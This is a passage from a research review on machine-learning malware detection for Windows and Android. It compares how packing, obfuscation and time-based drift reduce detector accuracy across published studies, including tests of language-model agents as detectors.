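These results explain Aghakhani and colleagues' findings better than they confirm them, because the main experiments use the same collection of programs from 2017. None of the six mixes contained unpacked malware, so the model never had to recognise malicious code that packing had not hidden. A small decision tree can also make a model seem to depend on fewer features than it does. Mohammed and Zhang repeated the analysis on EMBER, a public set of Windows files, and found that a single feature, such as how random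 the bytes were, dominated each time. But EMBER is not a fully separate test either, because Aghakhani and colleagues had taken many of their programs from it.

### Obfuscated Android apps

On Android, missed malware is the more common error. In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues compared eight published detectors, most of which they had to rebuild because the original code was not public. They trained each on 3,360 malicious and 3,360 harmless apps from 2012 to 2015. They then obfuscated a random tenth of the apps from the same years with a combination of renaming, code restructuring and encryption. Because these apps came from the same period as the training data, their age cannot explain the losses.

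| Detector | Malware detected, original | Malware detected, obfuscated | Goodware flagged, original | Goodware flagged, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 95.3% | 79.6% | 4.3% | 13.6% |
| DroidDet | 93.6% | 58.6% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| MaMaDroid | 93.0% | 53.3% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| AndroDialysis | 84.8% | 45.9% | 29.1% | 8.6% |
| HMMDetector | 82.4% | 91.1% | 56.0% | 77.9% |
| BasicBlocks | 82.3% | 17.2% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
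| ICCDetector | 80.0% | 27.9% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| DroidDetector | 47.2% | 15.7% | 33.5% | 21.1% |

Seven of the eight detected less malware. HMMDetector detected more, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 78% of the goodware. For six detectors, false alarms fell along with detection, so obfuscation made both malware and goodware look more harmless. The reverse happened with the learned Windows models. A plausible reason is that obfuscation was less closely associated with malware in the Android training data. Dong and colleagues, for instance, found renaming slightly less often in malware than in apps from Chinese stores.

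Drebin held up best, although its false alarms tripled. Hiding an app's code does not remove the features that Drebin takes from the manifest. However, AndroDialysis lost almost half of its detections even though it also relies on the manifest, using only the permissions an app requests and the kinds of message it can respond to.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Learning-based Android Malware Detectors under Challenging Environments*, obtained much milder results for some of the same detectors. They collected 15,356 apps from 2016 to 2020, trained 12 detectors on 80% of them, and made eight altered versions of 1,600 test apps, half of them malicious. The outcome depended on how a detector represents an app:

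- Detectors that use lists of strings, including Drebin, hardly changed. Drebin's F1 score never fell by more than 1.7%.
- Detectors that record which functions call which others usually lost little, but one version of MaMaDroid lost 52% of its F1 score in its worst test.
- Two detectors that turn an app's code into a picture and classify the picture lost 25.5% on average.

One of the two picture-based detectors lost 14% of its F1 score and the other lost 25% even when Gao and colleagues only took apps apart and put them back together, without obfuscating anything. The detectors had learned the exact arrangement of bytes in the code file, which a change of build tools could disturb as easily as a malware author could.

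The two studies tested Drebin differently, so their results are compatible. Gao and colleagues made one kind of change at a time, whereas Molina-Coronado and colleagues combined several and encrypted more of each app. Gao and colleagues also reported the F1 score, which can change less than the share of malware detected. Their training apps were newer and may have included more obfuscated ones. They checked for bias from obfuscated apps already in their data and concluded there was none, but that does not rule out some benefit from training on those apps.

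### Do common packers do much harm?

Some researchers think the damage from packing is exaggerated. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) trained static detectors on 16,611 harmless programs and on malware from 670 families, with 100 samples from each family. Tools that recognise known packers and similar protection software found them on 22% of the malware. Families with many packed samples were almost as easy to detect and identify as those with few. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between packing and accuracy was 0.015 for detecting malware and 0.0001 for naming its family.

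The families that were hardest to detect were mostly not packed. In eight of the ten with the lowest detection rates, known packers were present on 10% of samples or fewer. Four of the ten were viruses in the strict sense, meaning programs that insert their code into other software. Their samples differ from one another as much as the host programs do, the same problem a rider causes when it appears in many carriers.

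Dambra and colleagues explain the result by noting that common packers leave parts of a file untouched. A packer hides the program's instructions from static analysis but may keep headers, embedded files or a record of the compiler, and the detector uses what is left. Instruction sequences accounted for 23% of total feature importance for unpacked samples and 8% for packed ones, while the share for raw byte sequences rose from 49% to 62%.

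Aghakhani and colleagues had already found the same thing. When they trained and tested a detector on programs packed with a single packer, it flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of harmless programs and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malware. But the clues that survived packing were often incidental. One of the most useful was the header of a CAB file, a type of compressed archive that some programs contain. The header appeared in 6,717 harmless programs and 1,269 malicious ones in their original collection, so it helps a classifier, but it has no obvious connection with malicious behaviour.

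Dambra and colleagues' test could also miss harm from packing, because it measures accuracy for a family as the share of its malware that the detector catches. A detector that flagged every packed file would score very well, and its false alarms on packed goodware would not be counted. This objection applies less to their result for naming families, since knowing that a file is packed does little to show which of 670 families it belongs to.

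The packed share is also uncertain. Dambra and colleagues call their 22% a lower bound, because their tools may not recognise custom packers. The true share could be much higher, since similar tools could name the packer for only 7,582 (23%) of the 33,681 packed malicious programs in Aghakhani and colleagues' data. If many of the samples that Dambra and colleagues counted as unpacked were packed, comparing families would be of little use. They acknowledge that undetected custom packers may explain why some families were difficult for their models.

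For old datasets, the most important limitation of Dambra and colleagues' study is its random split, which generally put the same packers in the training and test sets. Aghakhani and colleagues had earlier left out each of nine packers in turn, training a detector on the other eight and testing it on programs from the missing one. The detector did fairly well on six of the packers, with false alarms on 5% to 17% of goodware. On the other three, false alarms reached 44%, 47% and 83%. One of those three removed version information that the other packers usually kept and that the detector relied on.

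Unfamiliar packing can also cause a detector to miss malware. When the researchers trained a detector on files from all nine packers and tested it on the packed programs in their original collection, it missed about 42% of the malware. Those programs came from real users' computers, and malware authors often use their own packers.

In the extreme case, packing leaves nothing in the file that a detector can use. Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, and even a detector trained on its output was only 73% accurate. Its accuracy was that high because the harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger. Without the features for file size and randomness, and with the other features chosen from a balanced set, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. More or newer training data of the same kind could not help with such a packer.

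The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. Packing does limited harm to a static detector if its training data include the same packers on both malware and goodware, but an old corpus cannot include packers that came into use after it closed. This probably makes detectors worse at handling packed files as their corpora age, although neither study measured the effect directly. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the detector on packers left out of its training data, but those packers were not newer than the rest.

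### Running the samples

Researchers respond to packing and obfuscation by running samples in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records which files a program opens, which other programs it starts and which servers it contacts. They do this because a packed program has to restore its code before running it, and ransomware still has to encrypt files however well its author has disguised it.

In practice, dynamic features have not replaced static ones. Dambra and colleagues ran their samples for up to five minutes each on virtual Windows 10 machines designed to look like real office computers. The detector using only static features had an F1 score of 0.957, compared with 0.926 for dynamic features alone and 0.948 for both together. Dynamic features were more uneven across families, perfectly separating 465 of the 670 from goodware, almost twice as many as static features did, but failing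 completely on some others.

Dynamic features may help most when malware is unfamiliar. On samples from families absent from the training data, the detector with dynamic features was right 89.8% of the time and the one with static features 81.5%. On a second set of malware, whose samples had no known family, static features did better, with 94.3% against 80.5% for dynamic ones. Using both kinds gave the best result on each set, 90.8% and 98.5%, so running samples seems worthwhile for a detector that has to deal with malware it was not trained on.

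The main difficulty is that many samples do very little in a sandbox. Some stop running if they detect that they are being monitored. Others need a missing file or instructions from a command-and-control server, the computer criminals use to control their malware. In more than half of the families that Dambra and colleagues studied, an average of about 77% of samples lacked some of the most useful dynamic information. The detector tended to be worse at naming families in which more samples had these gaps (a correlation of −0.43), but the gaps had no clear effect on whether it recognised samples as malware.

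These gaps are likely to be worse in an old corpus. More than half of Dambra and colleagues' samples were less than a day old when collected, by VirusTotal's records, and they had already discarded samples that did nothing at all. Criminals' servers often do not last for years, so an old sample may start, fail to reach its server and stop, leaving a record that looks like that of a harmless program with a broken connection. Some MalGenome apps downloaded their malicious part after installation, so if the server has gone, neither reading the file nor running it will reveal what the malware did. Anyone who wants dynamic features for a corpus therefore needs to run the samples while they are new and keep the recordings.

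## How fast does a detector lose accuracy as its training data age?

Researchers measure ageing by training a detector on older apps and testing it on newer ones. Tegegn and Rubin did this with 13 years of Android apps. Their six detectors caught an average of 80.3% of malware in the first year after the training data ended and 67.4% in the second. The loss varied greatly between periods. It reached 43.8 percentage points in the worst case, while in one case the detectors improved slightly.

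### Testing in order of time

A time-ordered test simulates what happens after a company releases a detector. Suppose researchers train a detector on apps from 2020, leave it unchanged, and score it separately on each month's apps from January 2021 through 2023. If the scores fall, the detector is losing accuracy as its training data age.

Many papers use random cross-validation instead. In the common tenfold version, researchers shuffle all the apps, divide them into ten equal parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the scores. As with the random splits in Drebin's original test, the training and test apps cover the same dates, so the scores can't show how accuracy falls as the training data age.

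Malware families make the problem worse. Suppose a new family appears in September 2022 and the collection has 100 samples of it. Each round of cross-validation trains the detector on about 90 of them and tests it on the rest. Ten samples of a family were enough to improve Drebin's detection of it considerably, so the detector will probably do well. In real use, a detector trained at the end of 2021 would have had no samples of that family.

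### Early measurements

Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues published one of the first comparisons of the two methods in *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications* (2014). They collected about 200,000 apps, mostly from Google's store and the Chinese store AppChina, and dated each one by when its developer compiled the code. The dates ran from August 2011 to August 2013. They labelled an app as malware if at least one of about 40 antivirus engines flagged it. Their detector was a random forest that used short blocks of instructions from an app's code as features.

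The researchers trained one detector on apps from the first month and another on apps drawn at random from the whole two years. Both training sets had the same number of apps and the same share of malware, so they differed mainly in the apps' dates. The detector trained on the random sample had precision and recall between 0.5 and 0.85, and its F1 score was roughly stable from month to month. The detector trained on the first month got considerably worse as the test apps became newer.

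Allix and colleagues then trained detectors on each month's data in turn. On average, precision stayed near 0.8 while recall fell, so most alarms were still correct but the detectors missed more and more malware. The researchers explain this in terms of lineages, their name for groups of malware that share behaviour or code. A detector can still recognise the lineages in its training data, but these make up less and less of the malware in circulation.

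Detectors trained on a later month and tested on earlier ones also did worse as the gap grew. A new collection therefore can't fully replace an old one, because it has too few examples of earlier malware.

Allix and colleagues reviewed how developers had tested eight Android detectors, including Drebin, and found no sign that any had ordered the apps by date. They published a peer-reviewed version as *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (2015), but random cross-validation remained common. In the first version of *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured its effect on well-known detectors. They used 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, about 10% of them malware, training the detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan and colleagues later extended the study to 259,230 apps and the test period to the end of 2018.

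| Detector | Test years | F1, tenfold cross-validation | F1, time-ordered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Drebin's score was more than a third lower in the time-ordered test of 2019 than in cross-validation, and almost half lower in the longer one. Ageing may not account for the whole difference, because the detectors also had fewer training examples in the time-ordered test. They trained only on apps from 2014, whereas in cross-validation they trained on nine tenths of the apps from all the years. Allix and colleagues avoided this problem by making their training sets the same size, although one month of apps is a small set by later standards.

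### Area under time

A two-year test with monthly scores produces 24 numbers for every detector. To make comparison easier, Pendlebury and colleagues combined them into one number, the area under time (AUT). They average each pair of neighbouring scores, add up these averages and divide the total by the number of pairs. If s₁ to s_N are the scores in N test periods, then:

AUT = [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (s_{N−1} + s_N)/2] / (N − 1)

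Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive periods. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is the mean of these three averages, 0.70. A detector with a perfect score in every period would have an AUT of 1.

AUT measures average performance, not the speed of decay. A detector that scored 0.7 in all four periods would have the same AUT of 0.70, even though it had not aged at all. AUT also depends on the length of the test. If the researchers had stopped after three periods, the first detector's AUT would have been 0.775. Measuring how quickly a detector ages therefore requires the score for each period as well.

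Even so, AUT can change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid's developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on data with far more malware than goodware, but its AUT over 24 months was 0.32, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Drebin did better than DeepDrebin in the first few months, though, and also did better in Kan and colleagues' longer test. That test used a different sample of apps and only the 10,000 most important features, so the two results are compatible, but they leave open which kind of model ages better.

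The choice of years matters as much as the length of the test period. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for each training year from 2014 to 2017. The table shows the AUT on one of their two datasets for Drebin and for MalScan, which analyses how an app's functions call one another.

| Trained on | Tested on | Drebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
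| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A researcher who ran only the last test would conclude that MalScan was slightly better, but the other three tests favour Drebin by a wide margin. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They recommend repeating the test over several periods and reporting the mean AUT with its standard deviation. Drebin's mean was 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.06. On the other dataset, which covers the same years, Drebin's AUT was never below 0.85, so a single figure for how fast Drebin loses accuracy would be misleading even for one period.

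### Six detectors over 13 years

Tegegn and Rubin repeated the test over many more periods. They also reviewed 158 detectors, 37% of which relied on the Drebin dataset. Only 60% of the papers ran both the new detector and an existing one to compare them.

Few of the detectors were available for a new test. Tegegn and Rubin found public code for 27. They excluded two that rely on running the samples, because most of the servers that the malware used no longer worked, and 15 of the remaining 25 would not run without substantial repairs. From the last ten they chose six:

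- Drebin and RevealDroid, which use lists or counts of features such as function calls.
- MaMaDroid and MalScan, which use the connections between functions.
- DetectBERT and InterpretDL, which process the code itself, as text and as a picture respectively.

The main dataset had 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2011 to 2023, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. All came from Google's store, so the detectors could not separate the classes by source. An app counted as malware only if at least five antivirus engines flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. If several apps had the same package name, the researchers kept only the latest.

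They divided the data into ten overlapping four-year windows, each starting a year after the previous one. In each window they trained the detectors on the first two years and tested them on the last two. They made eight more windows with malware from VirusShare. The table shows the share of AndroZoo malware that the detectors caught, averaged over the detectors.

| Training years | First test year | Second test year | Change (points) |
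|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 68.2% | 52.7% | −15.5 |
| 2012–2013 | 73.7% | 52.7% | −21.0 |
| 2013–2014 | 68.4% | 63.4% | −5.0 |
| 2014–2015 | 74.9% | 31.1% | −43.8 |
| 2015–2016 | 83.5% | 78.7% | −4.8 |
| 2016–2017 | 87.3% | 80.1% | −7.2 |
| 2017–2018 | 88.4% | 77.3% | −11.1 |
| 2018–2019 | 78.4% | 63.1% | −15.3 |
| 2019–2020 | 94.4% | 86.8% | −7.6 |
| 2020–2021 | 85.7% | 87.8% | +2.1 |
| Average | 80.3% | 67.4% | −12.9 |

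Recall fell in nine of the ten windows, but the average depends heavily on the one whose detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and 2015. Without it, the average loss would be 9.5 points. That window had the most training apps, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. The detectors also made many of the same mistakes in it, so combining several of them would have helped little. Of the apps that Drebin or RevealDroid misclassified, 72.9% were misclassified by both.

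The detectors' accuracy fell much less on harmless apps, from 92.4% in the first test year to 90.0% in the second. Like Allix and colleagues' detectors, they mainly failed by missing unfamiliar malware. The rise in false alarms, from 7.6% to 10.0% of harmless apps, is still important in an app store, where most apps are harmless.

Overall F1 scores, averaged over the detectors, ranged from 65.1% for the window starting in 2011 to 93.5% for the one starting in 2019. The test sets were half malware. When Tegegn and Rubin reduced that share to a tenth, F1 fell by an average of 19.7%.

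The later windows were generally easier. Drebin, from 2014, did better on them than on apps from around the time of its release. An old detection method can therefore still work well after retraining on recent apps, and malware has not simply become harder to detect every year. *McNdroid* similarly reports that detectors trained on apps from 2013 did not always do worst on the most distant years.

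On the VirusShare windows, average recall fell by only 2.2 points, from 86.0% to 83.8%. Tegegn and Rubin attribute the smaller loss to a flaw in the data. VirusShare has no harmless apps, so they had to take those from AndroZoo, and the two sources differed in ways unrelated to malicious behaviour. For example, the malicious apps averaged 7.3 MB and the harmless ones 17.5 MB. A detector can keep using such differences for years while the malware changes, so a badly matched dataset can make the detector seem to lose accuracy more slowly than it would in use.

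### Detecting malware by package names

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that ignores what an app does. Android developers organise their code into packages with names such as com.example.game, and an app normally contains many packages, including those of its libraries. The naive detector checks which of 1,000 package names occur in an app and weights them as Drebin weights its strings. A developer can change these names without changing what the code does.

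The naive detector's F1 score was on average only about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of the six. In the window starting in 2018, it outperformed all six. The researchers conclude that even on a carefully built dataset, a detector can score well without features that are meaningfully connected to malicious behaviour.

This makes any measured rate of decay harder to interpret. A detector may still work after two years because malware authors kept using the same libraries, rather than because it recognises malicious behaviour. If it stops working, the malware may be doing the same things as before under different names. Suppose a detector relies on the name of an advertising library that is present in half of all malware. If the library's owner renames it, the detector could miss much of that malware, even though the malware harms users as before. The average loss of 12.9 points therefore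 measures how quickly the detectors' clues went out of date, which may be faster or slower than the change in malicious behaviour.

The lost accuracy still matters to people whose phones get infected. Package names can also be useful clues, since members of a malware family share code and an unusual name can identify that code much as a signature would. The naive detector may have succeeded partly by recognising suspicious libraries and riders (the code added to repackaged apps). But a detector that relied on better evidence of malicious behaviour might lose accuracy at a quite different rate, and we can't predict that rate from these results.

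The dataset may also contain too little repackaged malware. A repackaged app often has the same package name as the original, and the researchers kept only one app for each name. They acknowledge that this could have removed some repackaged samples by mistake.

### How reliable are the dates?

Every time-ordered test depends on knowing how old the apps are, and there is no fully reliable way to find out. Allix and colleagues used the compilation date stored in an app's code file, as did Tegegn and Rubin. Chow and colleagues object that malware authors can easily change this date and that Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Tegegn and Rubin defend their choice by citing earlier research that found plausible compilation dates more reliable than the date VirusTotal first received an app. They left out apps with impossible dates, such as 1980. The apps from recent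 years that remained may be unusual, because they still had a believable date.

VirusTotal's dates can also be unreliable. Chow and colleagues compared them with the dates when apps appeared in Google's store. For malware published in 2023, the two sets of dates matched no better than if the researchers had assigned the later dates at random. They recommend using the store's publication dates to represent what its users encounter.

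The choice between compilation dates and first-submission dates can affect the measured decay in either direction. Criminals sometimes release old malware again, and a test based on compilation dates assigns it to the year it was first built. The later test periods then contain only newly built malware, which probably makes the detector's decline look steeper than it would to its users. Dates of first submission can make the decline look too gradual. If somebody first uploads a 2015 sample to VirusTotal in 2019, it counts as new malware, and an old detector may recognise it easily.

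### Do some features or algorithms age more slowly?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025), Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on several kinds of features. Their main dataset, KronoDroid, has 41,382 malicious and 36,755 harmless apps from 2008 to 2020. KronoDroid's makers ran the apps on real phones, and the dataset includes both static features and system calls, the requests a running app makes to the core of the operating system.

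Every kind of feature became less useful over time, but static features declined less. When Sabbah and colleagues ignored the apps' dates, a random forest was 98% accurate with static features and 94% accurate with dynamic ones. When they trained it on apps from 2008 to 2014 and tested it on later ones, its accuracy was 95% with static features and 76% with dynamic ones. This seems to conflict with Dambra and colleagues' finding that dynamic features helped with unfamiliar Windows malware families, but the experiments used different kinds of dynamic features as well as different operating systems. Dambra and colleagues recorded detailed events, such as which files a program opened, whereas KronoDroid's dynamic features are only counts of system calls, which may change when harmless parts of an app or of Android change.

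The choice of algorithm made little difference, although Sabbah and colleagues used default settings and might have found larger differences after tuning. Balancing the numbers of malicious and harmless apps generally gave steadier results on KronoDroid but did not stop the decline. Identifying which family a malware sample belonged to was much harder than detecting malware. Models trained on samples from 2008 to 2012 were only 37% accurate at this with static features and 47% with both kinds.

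These figures may understate the decay in detection. KronoDroid's malware and goodware come from different sources, the same weakness Tegegn and Rubin found in their VirusShare data. The collection also starts two years before the first known Android malware, so any malware dated 2008 or 2009 probably has the wrong date.

Detectors can also become easier to fool deliberately as their training data age. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reports that accuracy on both unaltered and deliberately altered samples falls as the gap between training and test years grows. It also reports that retraining on all the data collected so far reduces this loss but does not eliminate it.

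### Language models

Sabbah and colleagues also tested two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.3 and Exaone 3.5. They gave each model 30 labelled apps from one year as examples and asked it to classify apps from another year. Exaone's median F1 score was close to 1 on data from emulated phones, but both models' results still varied with the year.

This is weak evidence about how language models age. Each pair of years had only ten test apps, so one mistake changed the accuracy by ten percentage points. A larger test of Exaone, with 20 apps per pair, showed clear drops in some years. The researchers had also compressed each app's features into 30 numbers, so the models had no permission or function names to interpret and could make little use of any general knowledge of Android.

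Two newer systems let language models examine much more of an app. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that judge an app from its behaviour while it runs, without first training on labelled apps. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on AndroZoo apps from 2017 to 2021. Over the same test years, the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% to 61.50%. *MARD* (2026), which describes another group of agents, reports F1 scores above 84% in all five years.

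The agents may lose accuracy more slowly because they can reason about an app's purpose instead of relying only on features from an old corpus. But the tests probably favour them, because a language model available in 2026 is likely to have been trained on text from after 2021, possibly including security companies' reports on the same malware. CL-Malware had no such information about the years it was tested on. A fair time-ordered test would use apps that appeared after the language model's training had ended.

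*Moirae*'s agents also missed more malware in 2021, when recall fell to about 77%. Its developers say some apps did nothing malicious during the test run, a problem that also affects other dynamic detectors. Comparisons between *MARD* and *Moirae* are also uncertain, because CL-Malware was 71.43% accurate on apps from 2021 in *MARD*'s test, almost ten points better than in *Moirae*'s. The choice of apps or the test set-up must have made a considerable difference.

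### Is decay slower on Windows?

The available measurements suggest that Windows detectors lose accuracy more slowly than Android detectors. In a time-ordered test in *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector that uses EMBER's features had an F1 score of 0.948 on programs first seen between June and September 2023, and 0.905 on those from June to December 2024. The score of a second detector, which classifies pictures of programs, fell from 0.932 to 0.898. Kan and colleagues also found less pronounced drift in their Windows data than on Android.

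The Windows drop of about four points in roughly a year is much smaller than the 12.9 points in Tegegn and Rubin's Android study, but the Windows figure is for F1 and the Android figure is for recall, the measure that fell most on Android. The Windows test also covers only one 19-month period, which may not be typical. In the Android study, the detectors trained on data from 2020 and 2021 showed no loss of recall, even though detectors trained on other years did.

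## Is the loss caused by repacking, by new malware families or by changing apps?

The best evidence suggests that new or changed malware families cause more of the loss than changes in harmless apps do. Nobody has measured how much of the loss comes from repacking alone. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of malware detection under drift, warns that dividing a detector's errors among the different kinds of change can be extremely difficult in practice.

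### Four causes and the errors they produce

| Cause | What happens | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of known families | Authors repack, obfuscate or extend malware that is already in the corpus | More missed malware from families the detector used to catch |
| New families | Malware appears that shares little code with anything in the corpus | A sudden rise in missed malware, nearly all from families absent from the training data |
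| Changes in goodware | Developers adopt new libraries, packers or permissions | More false alarms, with little change in missed malware |
| Changes in Android | New releases add, restrict or remove functions | Both kinds of error, in many families and harmless apps at about the same time |

Repacking means packing the same program again with a different packer or encryption key, and it is only one way to alter a known family. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) distinguishes three types of change. In natural evolution, malware writers fix bugs or add features. In environmental evolution, a new compiler or library changes the file although the malicious code is the same. In polymorphic evolution, automated tools such as packers produce many copies that look different.

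The error patterns can be hard to tell apart. In *BODMAS*, a collection of timestamped Windows programs, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) describe a family called sfone that had 52 samples in their training month and 2,491 in the following May and June. Their family classifier did worse in those two months. The family was not new, and the drop could be due to new variants, too few training samples or both. Family labels can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that one popular "family" in the EMBER dataset, with 8,417 samples, was called "high", apparently from the antivirus verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)".

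### Two families behind most of a decline

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of a detector's decline on a widely used Android dataset, which covers 2014 to 2018 and extends the data from the first version of *TESSERACT*. They trained a Drebin-style detector on apps from the first six months. To keep the analysis manageable, they used only the five largest of the 177 malware families, after checking that the detector's decline looked similar to its decline on the full set.

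They then compared this detector with "oracle" models, which had seen part of each test month:

1. They split the month's apps in half and tested every model on the same half.
2. They trained one oracle on the original data plus all the apps in the other half.
3. They trained a second oracle on the original data plus only the malware in that half.

If the first oracle beats the original detector, the month's data contains information that the old training data lacked. If the second oracle does just as well as the first, that information was not about goodware. The two oracles performed almost equally, so Chow and colleagues concluded that changes in goodware contributed little to the loss.

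Next they took the three months in which the first oracle's lead grew fastest and counted the malware that only that oracle caught. In month 25 it was nearly all Airpush, and in months 31 and 52 it was Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua, which antivirus companies usually class as risky rather than plainly malicious, was absent from the first six months. Adding Dnotua samples from around month 31 to the training data improved detection considerably, although some drops remained. Airpush had been present from the start, but the features that best identified it had changed.

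The researchers also trained a separate detector on each family's early samples and tested it on later samples of all five families. For each family, the last column below gives the best result from a detector trained on one of the other four.

| Family tested | Trained on the same family | Best result from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100.0% | 7.1% (Kuguo) |
| Dnotua | 98.7% | 1.2% (Kuguo) |
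| Dowgin | 84.0% | 61.2% (Kuguo) |
| Airpush | 51.4% | 19.0% (Kuguo) |
| Kuguo | 36.8% | 93.7% (Dowgin) |

Revmob was easy to recognise throughout because its own web address remained the most important feature. Kuguo seems to have changed a great deal, yet a detector trained on early Dowgin samples caught 93.7% of it. A new family is therefore not always a problem, since a detector may catch most of its samples without having been trained on any of them. But training on any of the other four families did not help a detector catch Dnotua.

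The new samples did not necessarily teach the detector to recognise harmful behaviour. One of the two features that gained the most weight for Dnotua was the address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tool for tracking and advertising. The address appeared in 88.6% of Dnotua samples but also in 39.2% of goodware.

With only five families, one or two can easily dominate the result, and different families might be responsible in another dataset. Airpush is also an advertising library, so some of its changes may be ordinary updates by its developer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the way a dataset was collected can produce apparent drift.

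### How much do known families change?

Singh and colleagues found very little change in three Windows families, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient. They studied more than 3,500 samples dated from 2003 to 2009, which an antivirus company had already unpacked. They described each program by its pairs of neighbouring instructions. When they compared later samples with an early one, similarity did not steadily decline. A support vector machine was 99.87% accurate when trained on the older samples and 99.95% accurate when trained on the newer ones. They concluded that the packing and the malicious code evolved separately, so the code stayed recognisable once unpacked.

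However, 1,548 of the 1,902 Agent samples had one of three timestamps, all from late December 2008. Many were probably copies of the same few programs, and the samples are of little use for measuring change over several years. The high accuracy is weak evidence too, because all the goodware was Windows XP system files.

Research on Android has found more change within families. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) followed individual families in the KronoDroid dataset and found that models trained once on early samples were far less accurate than models retrained as the family changed. *McNdroid* reports large changes in the static features of some families, including Fusob. Features collected by running the apps changed less than static ones in some families and more in others, so the measured drift depends on both the family and the features.

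Yang and colleagues provide a direct comparison of new and known families on Windows. They trained a detector on about a month of malware and tested it on the next 12 months. In October 2019, the first test month, it missed 43.04% of malware from new families and 3.39% from known ones. But new families were rare. The published rates imply that they supplied about 158 of that month's 4,549 malicious samples:

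new families: 158 × 43.04% ≈ 68 missed

known families: 4,391 × 3.39% ≈ 149 missed

Known families therefore accounted for about 69% of the missed malware. The same calculation gives 65% to 85% for each of the 12 months. A sample from a new family was much more likely to be missed, but there were many more samples from known families. Even a freshly trained detector would have missed some of the samples from known families, so we can't attribute all of these misses to ageing.

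### Changes in goodware and in Android

Studies disagree about whether goodware changes over time. *Fast & Furious* (2022), a study of about 415,000 Android apps, reports that goodware generally stayed the same, which agrees with Chow and colleagues. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found the opposite when they tested their detectors on apps from 2016 to 2019. Drebin flagged 17.1% of the harmless apps as malware, compared with 4.3% of those from its training years.

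The training data may explain the difference. Molina-Coronado and colleagues used equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps. The drift forensics study used data with about nine harmless apps for every malicious one, so its training set probably covered more of the variety in harmless apps. Changes in harmless software can also be brief. One Windows detector that Yang and colleagues tested, set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, flagged 4.8% in February 2020 but was back to 0.1% in March.

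Changes in Android are especially hard to isolate because malware authors respond to them. *Fast & Furious* traces how malware adopted and dropped features over time. Functions for sending text messages disappeared and returned several times as Google restricted them. A permission to delete apps fell out of use after Android began asking the user to confirm each deletion. A researcher who looked only at families would count the resulting samples as altered versions of known malware, although the original cause was a change in Android.

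*MaMaDroid* (2016) reports that malware adopts some new Android functions in the same way as harmless apps, but some years later. A detector trained during that gap could learn to treat such a function as a sign of a harmless app, then miss malware that starts using it.

Comparing MaMaDroid with Drebin gives a rough test of how much changes in Android's functions matter. MaMaDroid groups function calls by package or broader category, and these groups change less than the individual functions that Drebin records. If function changes caused most of the loss, MaMaDroid should age more slowly. In Molina-Coronado and colleagues' tests, its false alarm rate hardly changed on the later apps (8.5% to 8.6%), but its detection rate fell from 93.0% to 72.1%, a bigger drop than Drebin's from 95.3% to 78.7%. This suggests that something other than function changes caused most of the missed malware, although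 the two detectors differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

### Old features with new examples

A corpus can become outdated because new apps contain features that it lacks, or because familiar features become more or less common in malware. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Overkill?*, separated these effects using about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They compared three detectors:

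- The first was trained on the first three months of 2015 and never updated.
- The second was retrained every month on the previous three months' apps, but always used the 20,000 features chosen at the start.
- The third was retrained in the same way and could also replace old features with new ones.

The first detector's performance declined. The other two stayed accurate and had almost identical scores, even though the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in recent apps, but these were enough for accurate detection. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Windows programs from 2017 and 2018.

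The result depended on correct labels. When a detector retrained on labels it had assigned itself, adding new features did improve the score. *Fast & Furious* also recommends updating the features, but its comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the better system also retrained its classifier while the other only updated its classifier.

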